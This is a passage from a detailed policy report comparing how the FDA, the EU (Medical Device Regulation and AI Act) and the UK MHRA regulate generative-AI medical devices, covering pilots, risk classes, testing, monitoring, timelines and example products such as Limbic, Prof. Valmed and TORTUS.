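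McGuireWoods says the clearance shows a viable pathway for products with patient-facing LLMs. That is fair for products built like UpDoc, but the clearance offers little help to a maker whose model would choose the diagnosis or treatment itself.

The FDA does not seem to have authorised any clearly generative device between September and early December 2026. The closest announcement came in late November, when Harrison.ai received a breakthrough designation for software that drafts radiology reports, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

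### Selling before authorisation under the TEMPO pilot

A few companies can offer a generative device before authorisation through a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes). The FDA agrees not to enforce certain requirements while the companies collect data from real patients. TEMPO works alongside ACCESS, a Medicare model that makes recurring payments for managing chronic conditions.

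FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* sets out who qualifies. The maker must be based in the United States and have a finished product, or one close to it, that meets the legal definition of a device. The product must accompany outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises, and it must not have the potential for serious risk to patients. The pilot covers four clinical areas:

- early risks to the heart, kidneys and metabolism, such as high blood pressure or prediabetes,
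- established disease of the same kind, such as diabetes or chronic kidney disease,
- chronic musculoskeletal pain,
- depression or anxiety.

The FDA expects to choose up to about ten makers in each area. These makers can ask the FDA not to enforce the requirement for premarket authorisation, the rules on investigational devices, or the rules on informed consent and ethics review in research. They can also ask for relief from parts of the quality system rules, although the FDA generally expects a compliant system. Any relief applies only to care that ACCESS is expected to cover, so a company that sold the same product elsewhere for the same purpose would need authorisation.

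In return, the maker collects and reports real-world data on its device. When selecting participants, the FDA looks for performance goals, a statistical analysis plan and interim reports, perhaps every six months, on adverse events and new risks. It also expects participants to apply for authorisation eventually, but sets no common deadline and discusses the timing with each company.

Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, became the first participant on 22 July 2026 (FDA, 2026). Its programme gives patients tailored guidance and AI insights, and helps screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes. Dexcom had added a generative feature to its over-the-counter sensors in 2024. It said the feature needed no premarket submission because it only made wellness recommendations. By 1 September, Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) listed three more participants: Limbic; SonderMind, which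 makes a behavioural health app; and Cadence, whose algorithm adjusts blood pressure drugs.

Limbic's product, Unpacked, gives the model the most clinical work. Its voice agent delivers therapy in 20-minute phone calls, while clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts and can take over. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* says the pilot could let Limbic reach 34 million Medicare beneficiaries. Far fewer will be eligible, because patients must be in ACCESS and have clinically significant depression or anxiety. Limbic also excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders.

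The FDA hasn't published the evidence it used to accept Limbic, but Innolitics describes a trial that Limbic's researchers published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. They randomly assigned 227 volunteers to one live session with a human therapist, a standalone LLM, or an LLM inside Limbic's layer of safety and clinical reasoning software. Twenty-two clinicians scored the transcripts for therapeutic skill without knowing who or what had led each session. Sessions with Limbic's layer averaged 4.5, against 3.2 for the standalone models, and scored higher than sessions with human therapists.

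That is good evidence that the layer improves a session, but not that patients recover. The volunteers had mild concerns such as low mood, reported no risk of self-harm, and had only one session each. Limbic's detector for messages about suicide or harm to others had an F1 score of 0.69, which combines the share of risky messages it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If those two rates were equal, it would miss about three risky messages in ten, which makes Limbic's other safeguards, including the supervising clinicians, important.

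### How the August 2026 discussion paper came about

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee devoted its first meeting, on 20 and 21 November 2024, to generative devices. RAPS reported that the committee's members disagreed about whether the FDA, manufacturers or health systems should be accountable for these devices, and that some questioned whether the agency should be involved at all. Peter Elkin of the University at Buffalo argued that local governance probably matters more than national, because values are often local. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that the medical device lobby AdvaMed said afterwards that the FDA already had enough power, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated pathways.

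The 30-page discussion paper of August 2026 grew out of that meeting and contains 26 questions. It is the most detailed account so far of what the agency might ask a maker to prove, but it isn't guidance and doesn't settle which functions are devices.

### Two axes of risk

The paper places each function on two axes. One is activity, meaning how independently the software acts, and it has four steps:

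1. It gives information that doesn't direct anyone, such as a cardiovascular risk score.
2. It directs an action, for example by urging someone to seek emergency care.
3. It acts under a clinician's supervision.
4. It acts autonomously.

The other axis is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high risk, even though the software only provides information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is lower risk than autonomously starting orders for clot-dissolving drugs in a stroke.

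Other facts can change where a function falls on the grid. The same output may be riskier when it goes to a patient instead of a professional, or to a generalist instead of a specialist, because the recipient may be less able to spot a mistake. When software decides how urgently someone needs care, the FDA counts overestimates of urgency as errors as well as underestimates. A symptom chatbot that sent every user to hospital would miss few emergencies but still do harm.

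A maker can work out roughly where its product sits on the grid. But Covington points out that the FDA doesn't say how much evidence each region would require, or how the regions correspond to Classes I to III.

### Testing competence before sale

The FDA bases its approach to testing on how medicine assesses doctors. Examiners test a doctor's knowledge and skill rather than every case the doctor might meet, supervisors watch the doctor work, and assessment continues afterwards. A generative device would similarly go through benchmarking (standard tests outside patient care) and then clinical confirmation. The maker would have to test the finished product with its prompts, retrieved documents and filters, because good results for the foundation model alone would be weak evidence of how the device performs.

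Innolitics lists ten elements of benchmarking, from which a maker would choose according to the device's use and risk:

| Element | What the tests would look for |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Too little or too much escalation, slow escalation, false reassurance |
| Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation and to gradual drift; needless refusals also count as failures |
| Calibration | False confidence where evidence is contested or outdated |
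| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special populations |
| Gathering information | Useful follow-up questions, complete lists of diagnoses, no premature conclusions |
| Quantitative work | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Communication | Plain language, empathy, no coercion, limits on automation bias |
| Robustness | Consistency across repeated runs, rewordings and long conversations |
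| Subgroup performance | Differences by demographic group, dialect, accent or literacy |
| Agentic competence (agents only) | Safe planning, noticing tool errors, human checks before irreversible actions |

Public benchmarks have known weaknesses. The questions may have been in a foundation model's training data, many models may already score near the maximum, and the cases may not resemble real patients. The FDA asks whether qualified outside organisations could keep secret test sets or run part of the assessment, according to Wilson Sonsini. It would also want graders, including any LLM used as a grader, to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer.

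Clinical confirmation could take five forms, in roughly increasing order of rigour:

1. **Retrospective evaluation** runs the device on inputs that real patients have already provided.
2. **Shadow deployment** runs it on live cases while hiding its outputs from those giving care.
3. **Standardised patients**, usually trained actors, take it through set scenarios.
4. **Clinician adjudication** has clinicians judge real cases and the device's outputs.
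5. **A prospective study** tests it on new participants, sometimes with random assignment.

The FDA doesn't think every device needs a prospective study. But the two easiest forms of testing, retrospective and shadow, don't work well for a chatbot. Innolitics points out that the device's reply changes what the patient says next, so a tester can't replay an old conversation through a new model, or test one silently during a live conversation, where its replies never reach the patient. Retrospective or shadow testing could work for use (c), suggesting diagnoses to doctors from a finished set of findings, but use (d) would need actors or real patients.

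The right comparison for a device is also undecided. The FDA suggests a panel of qualified clinicians or a median clinician in practice, and asks whether some devices should be compared with the care patients would otherwise get, such as a delayed specialist visit or no care. This choice may matter more than any of the ten elements, because a mediocre chatbot that fails when compared with a doctor could still pass when compared with no care.

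### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after it

In its most consequential proposal, the FDA is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors it more closely after sale. Wilson Sonsini describes three monitoring methods: repeating the benchmarks on a schedule and after important changes, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for drift in performance. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this monitoring, and who would check those systems.

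Innolitics strongly favours requiring less premarket evidence in exchange for more monitoring after release. It argues that a premarket study covers one model version and one population, and can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. The consultancy sells help with FDA submissions and has campaigned for this exchange since 2024, but its point about changing models is sound, because a trial of last year's model is weak evidence about this year's.

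The trade also exposes some patients to a device's failures before anyone has found them. It protects later patients only if the maker looks for problems and somebody makes it act on them. Innolitics itself says it is unclear how the FDA would enforce monitoring duties, and Lenz notes that the device centre has offered a similar trade in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

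The FDA is considering a range of controls for changes made to a device after sale, Arnold & Porter reports. Some changes might need only a record in the maker's quality system, while others would need authorisation first. Limbic's trial suggests one way to prepare for switching foundation models. Its researchers tested four models, which varied in quality on their own but performed similarly inside Limbic's layer. A maker with such results would have a better case for including a model swap in its change control plan.

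### Foundation models and agents

Because device makers often can't inspect the models they build on, the FDA suggests a voluntary foundation model device master file, which would let the model's developer send confidential information directly to the agency. The file might cover the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and a commitment to give notice of updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this to how drug regulators learn what is in a gel capsule that another company makes.

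Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that a master file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that each device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective. The weakness is that the file is voluntary. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose", and a company that sells a model to millions of customers may see little reason to submit one for a few device makers.

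The FDA says some agents would be devices and others would not, and it doesn't propose a separate system for them. It asks whether agents that plan several steps or use outside tools need extra testing. The agentic element includes human checks before irreversible actions because an agent may complete several steps before a person sees the first mistake.

### The comments and the doubts about legal authority

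The more than 500 comments on the paper came from patients, healthcare providers and companies. One dispute is about scope. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants the FDA not to apply them to software that isn't legally a device. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, even when they aren't marketed for health. The Chamber's position fits the statute better, but it would leave the chatbots that most people use outside the framework.

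Another dispute is over who should be responsible for these devices. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want responsibility to rest with developers. Pennic (2026) reports in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* that the telehealth group ATA Action also wants manufacturers held accountable, and asks for change control plans and joint federal and state "sandboxes" for trying out products under supervision.

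Monitoring may be the hardest point to settle. Kellie Owens, the NYU ethicist, welcomed the FDA's focus on it because she thinks current standards are too loose. Healthcare Dive reported that AdvaMed, in an earlier consultation on AI devices, opposed universal monitoring requirements and preferred to rely on existing quality rules. If makers accepted the lighter premarket evidence and also avoided universal monitoring, patients would lose protection both before and after a device reaches the market.

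The FDA expressly leaves open whether its current powers cover its proposals. Lenz thinks they cover the premarket proposals but that the monitoring proposals may require new authority. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act already lists postmarket surveillance among the special controls for Class II devices, and Innolitics says the FDA has included such surveillance in a few recent De Novo decisions. For premarket approval, the Act requires the agency to consider whether postmarket controls could reduce the effectiveness data it needs, but this provision doesn't mention safety.

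The FDA's powers over the companies that train foundation models are much less clear, because most of these companies don't make medical devices. The agency can refuse to authorise a product whose maker can't explain the model inside it, but would probably need a new law to make the model's developer provide that explanation.

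## Meeting European Union device law and the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already requires developers of foundation models to share information with the companies that build on them. It applies alongside the Medical Device Regulation. A company with a medical product has to start with device law, because the AI Act's strictest requirements mostly depend on how device law classifies the product.

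### When software has a medical purpose

The Medical Device Regulation (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, 2017) treats software as a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, predicting, treating or alleviating disease.

EU countries coordinate their device rules through the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG). Its advice doesn't bind anyone, but makers and assessors rely on it. MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), revised in June 2025, breaks the decision into five questions:

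1. Is the product software?
2. Is it an accessory to a medical device, or does it control or influence one? If so, device law covers it.
3. Does it do more with data than store, archive, transmit or simply search it?
4. Does it do this for the benefit of individual patients?
5. Does its maker intend it for a medical purpose?

Unless question 2 settles the matter, software is a device only if the answers to questions 3, 4 and 5 are all yes. A language model will usually pass question 3 because it generates new text. Even a search function isn't "simple" if it uses language processing for a medical purpose. A tool that only retrieves scientific literature or describes generic treatment pathways fails question 4, and e-mail and word-processing software fails question 5. The risk of harm doesn't affect whether software is a device.

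The EU has no counterpart to the US exclusion for decision-support software that lets a professional review the basis for its recommendations. MDCG's examples of devices include software in a record system that analyses a patient's results, history and symptoms and recommends therapies to a professional. A vendor may therefore be able to sell a diagnostic aid in the US without a regulator's review but need an outside assessment to sell the same product in the EU.

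### How Rule 11 sets the risk class

The regulation has four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Rule 11 in its Annex VIII assigns most software to one of them:

- **Class IIa** is the default for software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment.
- **Class IIb** applies if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention.
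- **Class III** applies if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration.
- **Class I** covers all other software, except software that monitors physiological processes, which is in Class IIa or IIb.

MDCG considers the rule's wording on diagnosis and treatment to cover medical software in general, so little medical software stays in Class I. This matters because makers of ordinary Class I products assess their own products.

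MDCG limits the "may cause" test to harm that is reasonably likely if the software's information is wrong. Taken literally, "may cause" death would put a great deal of software in Class III, since a wrong diagnosis of almost anything can occasionally kill. MDCG also offers a table, based on work by an international forum of device regulators, that combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with the importance of the information to the decision. In a critical condition, software that diagnoses or treats corresponds to Class III, software that guides a professional's management to Class IIb, and software that only informs the professional to Class IIa. A maker's description of how doctors will use an output can therefore change the class.

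### What a notified body checks

Products in Class IIa and above need a certificate from a notified body, which the maker chooses and pays. According to MDCG 2025-6 (MDCG, 2025), the notified body audits the maker's quality management system, reviews technical documentation and carries out inspections. The maker must also use clinical evidence to show that the product performs as claimed.

Before it issues a certificate, the notified body has to assess the technical file for at least one representative device from each category in Class IIa and each narrower "generic device group" in Class IIb. A company with several similar products could therefore sell one whose file no outsider has examined.

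### The example hospital's four uses in the EU

If the example hospital were in the EU and bought finished products for its four uses, the likely answers would be:

| Use | Medical device? | Likely class |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Writing visit notes | Probably not, if the software only records the visit | None |
| (b) Drafting replies to patients | No for appointments; yes if the maker intends it to interpret results or recommend treatment | IIa or higher |
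| (c) Suggesting diagnoses to doctors | Yes | IIa to III, depending on the conditions covered |
| (d) Symptom chatbot for patients | Yes | Probably IIb or III |

Use (a) is the least certain. A summary is new medical text, and under MDCG's guidance, software that creates or modifies medical information can count as a device if it does so for a medical purpose. A vendor that sells a scribe as a way to save typing has a good case that the scribe isn't a device. If the vendor advertises that the notes will catch missed diagnoses, it has declared a medical purpose.

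For use (c), showing the doctor the basis for each suggestion may help to justify a lower class, but the software is still a device. In use (d), no professional is there to catch an error. A chatbot that tells someone with a heart attack to stay at home could cause a death, so Class IIa would be hard to defend unless the maker limited the chatbot to minor complaints.

### When the AI Act treats a device as high-risk

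Under the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and must be assessed by a notified body under device law. According to MDCG's answers, which the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board also endorsed, AI devices in Classes IIa, IIb and III are high-risk, but ordinary Class I devices and devices that a hospital makes for itself under a special exemption are not. The AI Act doesn't change a product's device class.

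The "provider" of a high-risk device is normally its manufacturer. Once the duties apply, it must:

- manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the product's life,
- use training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and check them for bias,
- build in automatic logging and a way for people to oversee the system,
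- give deployers instructions that let them interpret the outputs,
- test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance,
- protect it against attacks such as data poisoning,
- monitor it after sale, including its interactions with other AI systems.

Manufacturers can keep one set of technical documentation for both laws and build the AI Act's duties into their existing quality system. The notified body checks both sets of requirements in one procedure.

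The data requirement is hardest to meet for a maker that can't see its foundation model's training data. MDCG 2025-6 doesn't mention language models or explain what such a maker should do. The AI Act requires the maker and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the maker needs to comply. This duty applies even to suppliers that release general-purpose models under a free and open-source licence. The FDA's proposed master file, by contrast, would be voluntary.

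The rules are also hard to apply to updates. A notified body can approve planned changes in advance for devices that keep learning after sale, much as the FDA does with a predetermined change control plan. But a foundation model that the supplier replaces every few months doesn't fit this category, because it changes by replacement rather than by continued learning. MDCG expects future EU guidance on change plans to build on international work.

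### What a hospital must do as a deployer

Under the AI Act, a hospital that uses a high-risk system is its "deployer". Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must ensure any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also monitor the system, tell the provider about risks and serious incidents, and suspend use if the system presents a risk. They must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and tell staff and their representatives that such a system will be used at work before using it.

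Providers and deployers also have a duty of AI literacy, whether or not their systems are high-risk. Until July 2026, they had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. Since then, they have only had to take measures to help staff develop AI literacy, and don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Stand-alone health uses in Annex III

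Annex III of the AI Act makes some uses high-risk whether or not the software is a device. Three of them bear directly on healthcare:

- deciding, for a public authority, whether someone is eligible for essential public services, including healthcare,
- assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance,
- sorting emergency calls, dispatching emergency services and triaging emergency patients.

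Providers of systems listed in Annex III of the AI Act generally assess their own compliance without a notified body. They may conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task, but they must document that conclusion and register the system in an EU database. Public bodies, private providers of public services and health insurers must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they deploy a high-risk system listed in Annex III. They don't have to do this for systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices.

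Annex III doesn't clearly cover a private insurer's use of a model to decide whether to pay for a treatment, because the insurer isn't setting a price and usually isn't acting for a public authority. This is one of the most contested uses of AI in health insurance.

A symptom chatbot may fall under both device law and the entry on emergency triage. In that case its provider follows the device procedure.

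### What developers of general-purpose models owe

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models for regulators, explain the models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses a systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, must also evaluate them, run adversarial tests, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack.

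None of these duties requires a developer to show that its model gives sound medical advice. They help the maker of a medical product understand the model it is built on, but the maker still has to produce the clinical evidence.

### The timetable after July 2026

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

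| Date | What applies or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices; AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Chatbots must let people know they are dealing with AI; the EU's AI Office gains enforcement powers |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to limit duplicated duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses (originally August 2026) |
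| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices (originally August 2027) |

The law firm White & Case notes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the delay gives businesses more time but doesn't materially reduce the work. Cooley also advises companies to keep preparing. Notified bodies can assess high-risk AI under their existing device designation if a regulator has already checked their competence to do so, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

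The new regulation doesn't specify which date applies to a device that also appears in Annex III. The provider of an emergency triage chatbot could argue for August 2028 because the device procedure governs the chatbot's assessment, but a cautious provider would prepare for December 2027.

### Why medical devices stayed under both laws

The July 2026 regulation moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. For products in Section B, most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

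Medical devices stayed in Section A. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the European Parliament had proposed moving them too, and the trade associations MedTech Europe and BVMed wanted makers to meet the AI requirements through device law alone. Negotiators rejected this in the final compromise. The regulation's recitals cite the risk of overlap and the sector's "specific nature" to justify how machinery is treated, but give no reason for treating medical devices differently. Perhaps the negotiators preferred to leave the question to the separate revision of device law that the Commission had already proposed.

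Industry argues for one regime because device makers already have quality systems, risk management, outside assessment and monitoring after sale. A second law adds documents and another set of concepts to interpret, even when the same notified body checks everything. The case for two regimes is that device law, as MDCG points out, doesn't explicitly address risks specific to AI. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's 2026 regulation list several of these risks, including bias, unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency.

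The argument about AI risks is a convincing reason to have these requirements for language models, but not to keep them in a separate law. The EU's approach to machinery shows that it can move such requirements into a product law. The danger is that the EU could remove devices from the AI Act before device law contains an adequate replacement.

For now, the Commission has to reduce duplication through delegated acts, which are secondary legislation that the Parliament or the Council can block. It may limit a provider's duty only if device law gives at least equal protection and the AI Act's overall level of protection doesn't fall. Quality management seems an obvious candidate, automatic logging much less so. The power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so the Commission can't use it to limit a hospital's duties as a deployer under Article 26. The Commission must also publish guidelines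 by 1 August 2027 on how to combine the two laws. Taylor Wessing stresses that makers must prepare to comply with both laws until the limits exist.

### The proposed revision of device law

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 16 December, would simplify device law and amend the list of product laws in the AI Act's Annex I. Taylor Wessing explains that device rules would become the main framework and the AI Act would apply only to a limited extent, with notified bodies handling AI-specific requirements in the ordinary device assessment. The proposal could therefore still give industry the single regime it failed to get in July.

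The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) also amend Annex VIII, which contains Rule 11. If the final text changed that rule to put more software in Class I, that software would no longer need assessment by a notified body, and it would no longer be high-risk under the current AI Act.

The proposal isn't law, and in summer 2026 MedTech Europe's *New EU rules make it easier to keep trusted medical devices* described the revision as ongoing. Makers have to plan for August 2028 without knowing whether the Parliament and the Council will agree on a different system before then.

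### A certified product, Prof. Valmed

At least one LLM-based product has passed the device assessment. In April 2025, the German technology association VDE, whose experts had worked with the company behind the product, announced that a notified body had certified Prof. Valmed in Class IIb (VDE, 2025). VDE called it the first AI-supported clinical decision support tool to reach that class in the EU.

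Prof. Valmed, a tool for medical professionals, uses a language model to search a database of validated medical sources and answers with references, according to heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device*. T-Systems, a commercial partner, says the product also takes the patient's history and records into account. In the US, a similar design might qualify for the decision-support exclusion and need no authorisation.

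The references let a doctor check an answer, but they don't guarantee that the answer reflects its source correctly or that the source is right for the patient. Class IIb is also questionable for a broad tool, because doctors will sometimes ask about conditions where a wrong answer could kill. That class makes more sense if the product only guides a professional who makes the decision, as in MDCG's table.

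The certificate shows that a notified body accepted the maker's evidence for this product and its declared purpose. It doesn't cover other products built on the same foundation model. Device law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and Class III devices, so a hospital considering a Class IIb product may have to ask the maker for its clinical evaluation. Before buying, it should ask which questions the maker tested, how often the answers were wrong, and which version of the language model produced them.

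### General-purpose chatbots with no declared medical purpose

Because EU law relies mainly on the maker's own statements, a disclaimer probably matters more there than in the US. A chatbot that explains symptoms to millions of people can stay outside device law if its maker consistently presents it as a general assistant. It then needs no clinical evidence, and it is high-risk under the AI Act only if it falls under Annex III.

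Some products make medical claims without certification. Stephen Gilbert, a critic of unapproved medical chatbots, called for enforcement against "clear cases where unsafe LLM apps are on the market" in a statement from TU Dresden (2024). Enforcement would help there, but it wouldn't apply to a general chatbot whose developer makes no medical claims.

The classification also affects who supervises the product. If one company develops both the model and the chatbot, the EU's AI Office alone enforces the AI Act against it, with an exception for systems related to regulated products such as medical devices. The AI Office may therefore supervise a general chatbot that gives medical advice without a device authority ever being involved.

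### Hospitals that adapt a model themselves

A hospital that configures a general model to suggest diagnoses has given it a medical purpose, and seems to have made a device. Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation exempts such in-house devices from most of device law, including assessment by a notified body, but they must still meet its general safety and performance requirements. The main conditions are that the hospital:

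- doesn't transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale,
- makes and uses it under an appropriate quality management system,
- justifies why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance,
- documents the design and publishes a declaration about the device,
- reviews experience from clinical use and corrects problems.

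The condition about equivalent devices will become harder to meet as companies certify more products. For use (c), the example hospital would have to explain why Prof. Valmed or a similar product wouldn't be adequate. For use (d), it isn't clear that a chatbot patients use at home counts as being used only within the hospital, as the exemption requires.

MDCG concludes that in-house devices aren't high-risk under the AI Act, because no notified body assesses them. It acknowledges their "inherent possible risks" and promises further guidance. Its reasoning covers only the rule that makes some medical devices high-risk, so an in-house tool for emergency triage could still be high-risk under Annex III, in which case the hospital would take on the duties of a provider.

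The hospital might also have to do so without help from the model's supplier. Under the 2026 regulation, if someone else turns a provider's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must hand over documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing. But the provider has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may make this change. A supplier can write that into its standard terms, and the hospital would then have to negotiate for the information it needs.

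### The years before the high-risk duties apply

Device law and data protection law already apply in full to a certified product, but the AI Act's rules on representative data, logging and human oversight don't apply until August 2028. Until then, a notified body may ask about these matters as part of ordinary risk management, but it can't rely on the AI Act's specific requirements.

A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin must meet them only if its design later changes significantly, and the same exemption covers later copies of the same type and model. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, although it isn't obvious that every public hospital counts as a public authority.

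Replacing the foundation model in a language model product would probably be a significant change, so the maker would lose the exemption. This gives the maker a reason to leave an older model in clinical use.

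## The United Kingdom, Asia-Pacific regulators and the World Health Organization

Great Britain still regulates medical devices under rules from 2002 that derive from older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's current regulation. The British rules leave some medical software in the lowest risk class, Class I, where manufacturers certify their own products. The National Health Service (NHS) adds its own safety standards and purchasing conditions, which also apply to software that isn't a medical device.

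### When the MHRA treats a language model as a device

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) looks mainly at what a developer claims when deciding whether a model is a medical device. In *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), the agency said that a general-purpose model is unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claims, but that a model someone develops, adapts or directs towards a medical purpose probably is. It also warned that companies building on open-source models may lack the development records that software standards call for. It acknowledged that compliance may be difficult but said such products are not exempt.

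On 29 July 2026 the agency applied this test to documentation scribes. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) gives nine examples. A scribe is not a device if a clinician reviews its output and it only does tasks like these:

- transcribing or summarising a consultation,
- sorting what was said into structured fields, such as a list of current medications,
- suggesting clinical codes for conditions that someone named aloud,
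- drafting a letter or discharge summary from the conversation and the patient's record.

A scribe becomes a device if it offers "generated insights" with possible diagnoses or treatments, even if an on-screen warning says the feature doesn't replace ordinary diagnosis. An agent that decides which follow-up tests a patient needs and orders them is also a device. Summarising alone doesn't make a scribe a device, but advertising can. In one example, a plain summariser counts as a device only because its maker claims it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes."

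A test based on claims is harder to apply to hallucinations. The MHRA says that unintended outputs don't in themselves give a product a new intended purpose, though it expects makers to design against them before resorting to warnings. A scribe can therefore stay outside device law even if it occasionally invents a diagnosis, but not if it is designed to suggest correct ones.

A scribe that counts as a device is in Class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis", and otherwise usually in Class I. A product allows direct diagnosis if it gives the diagnosis itself, supplies decisive information for it, or is claimed to do a clinician's diagnostic work. The MHRA's example is a product that estimates the probability of a disease from a consultation, if the maker intends people to rely on the estimate when choosing treatment. Class IIa products need a certificate from an approved body, the British counterpart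 of a notified body. For software that patients use themselves, an indicative diagnosis may count as direct diagnosis, so the example hospital's symptom chatbot would probably be in Class IIa.

### What the AI Airlock tested

The AI Airlock is the MHRA's regulatory sandbox, in which companies and regulators try out existing rules on real products. The pilot, which ran from April 2024 to March 2025, attracted 40 applications, and four products completed it, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*. The MHRA's *Exploring AI in healthcare* (2025) describes how Automedica used one of the pilot's products, SmartGuideline, to explore a way to make LLM-based decision support more accurate.

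The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers seven more products, chosen from 51 applications. The most informative test involved TORTUS, a scribe that its maker had self-certified as a Class I device. Without active guardrails, about 39% of real notes contained possible out-of-scope content, such as material that strayed towards clinical advice. With guardrails, 20% did.

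Those percentages make the problem look larger than the company's other measure, the share of text chunks in the notes that were out of scope. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), which contains TORTUS's own account, reports that a system for removing hallucinations cut this share from 2.9% to 1.3%. The two measures are consistent if a typical note has about 17 chunks and the errors fall among them at random. Even with that system, a doctor signing twenty notes would expect about four to contain something questionable.

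TORTUS ran the tests itself. The report's appendices include a "drift metric prompt", so a language model probably did at least some of the scoring. The MHRA concluded from another product in the programme that such scoring isn't enough assurance on its own.

A second safeguard, which blocks instructions that conflict with the scribe's purpose, worked well in simulated tests but had no significant effect on real notes, where users weren't trying to manipulate the scribe. A vendor that gave a hospital only the simulated results would have shown that its product resists manipulation that hardly anyone attempts.

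Participants in the Airlock's workshops also raised doubts about relying on clinicians to catch errors. They thought people would check less carefully as a product proved reliable, making the remaining errors harder to catch. This was expert opinion, and the programme didn't measure this effect.

Numan, a weight-loss company, brought a conversational product that it had positioned as wellness support to a workshop. No single feature looked like a medical device to participants, but their view shifted when the product combined clinician-reviewed test results, a long memory of the user and advice tailored to the user's condition. A company that adds such features one at a time could turn a wellness product into a medical device without ever deciding to.

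NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, tested a tool called Safe Summarisation that drafts discharge summaries. The tool's predetermined change control plan covered replacing the foundation model, unlike the plan for UpDoc, the insulin app in the US. Each kind of change had its own triggers, evidence requirements and human sign-off. However, the British government's draft device regulations would allow such plans only for products that an approved body oversees. This would exclude Class I devices, and a tool that only drafts discharge summaries is probably not a device under the July guidance.

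### The NHS clinical safety standards

Two NHS standards apply in England whether or not the software is a medical device. DCB0129 requires the maker to appoint a clinical safety officer, manage clinical risks throughout development and document the results. DCB0160 requires the organisation using the product, such as a hospital, to repeat this work for its own setting. The organisation identifies what could go wrong, records each hazard in a log and writes a safety case explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

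The hospital's own assessment matters because the same scribe can be riskier in one place than another. A wrongly transcribed drug name may be easy to spot in a quiet clinic with the patient's medication list on the screen, but much harder in a crowded emergency department.

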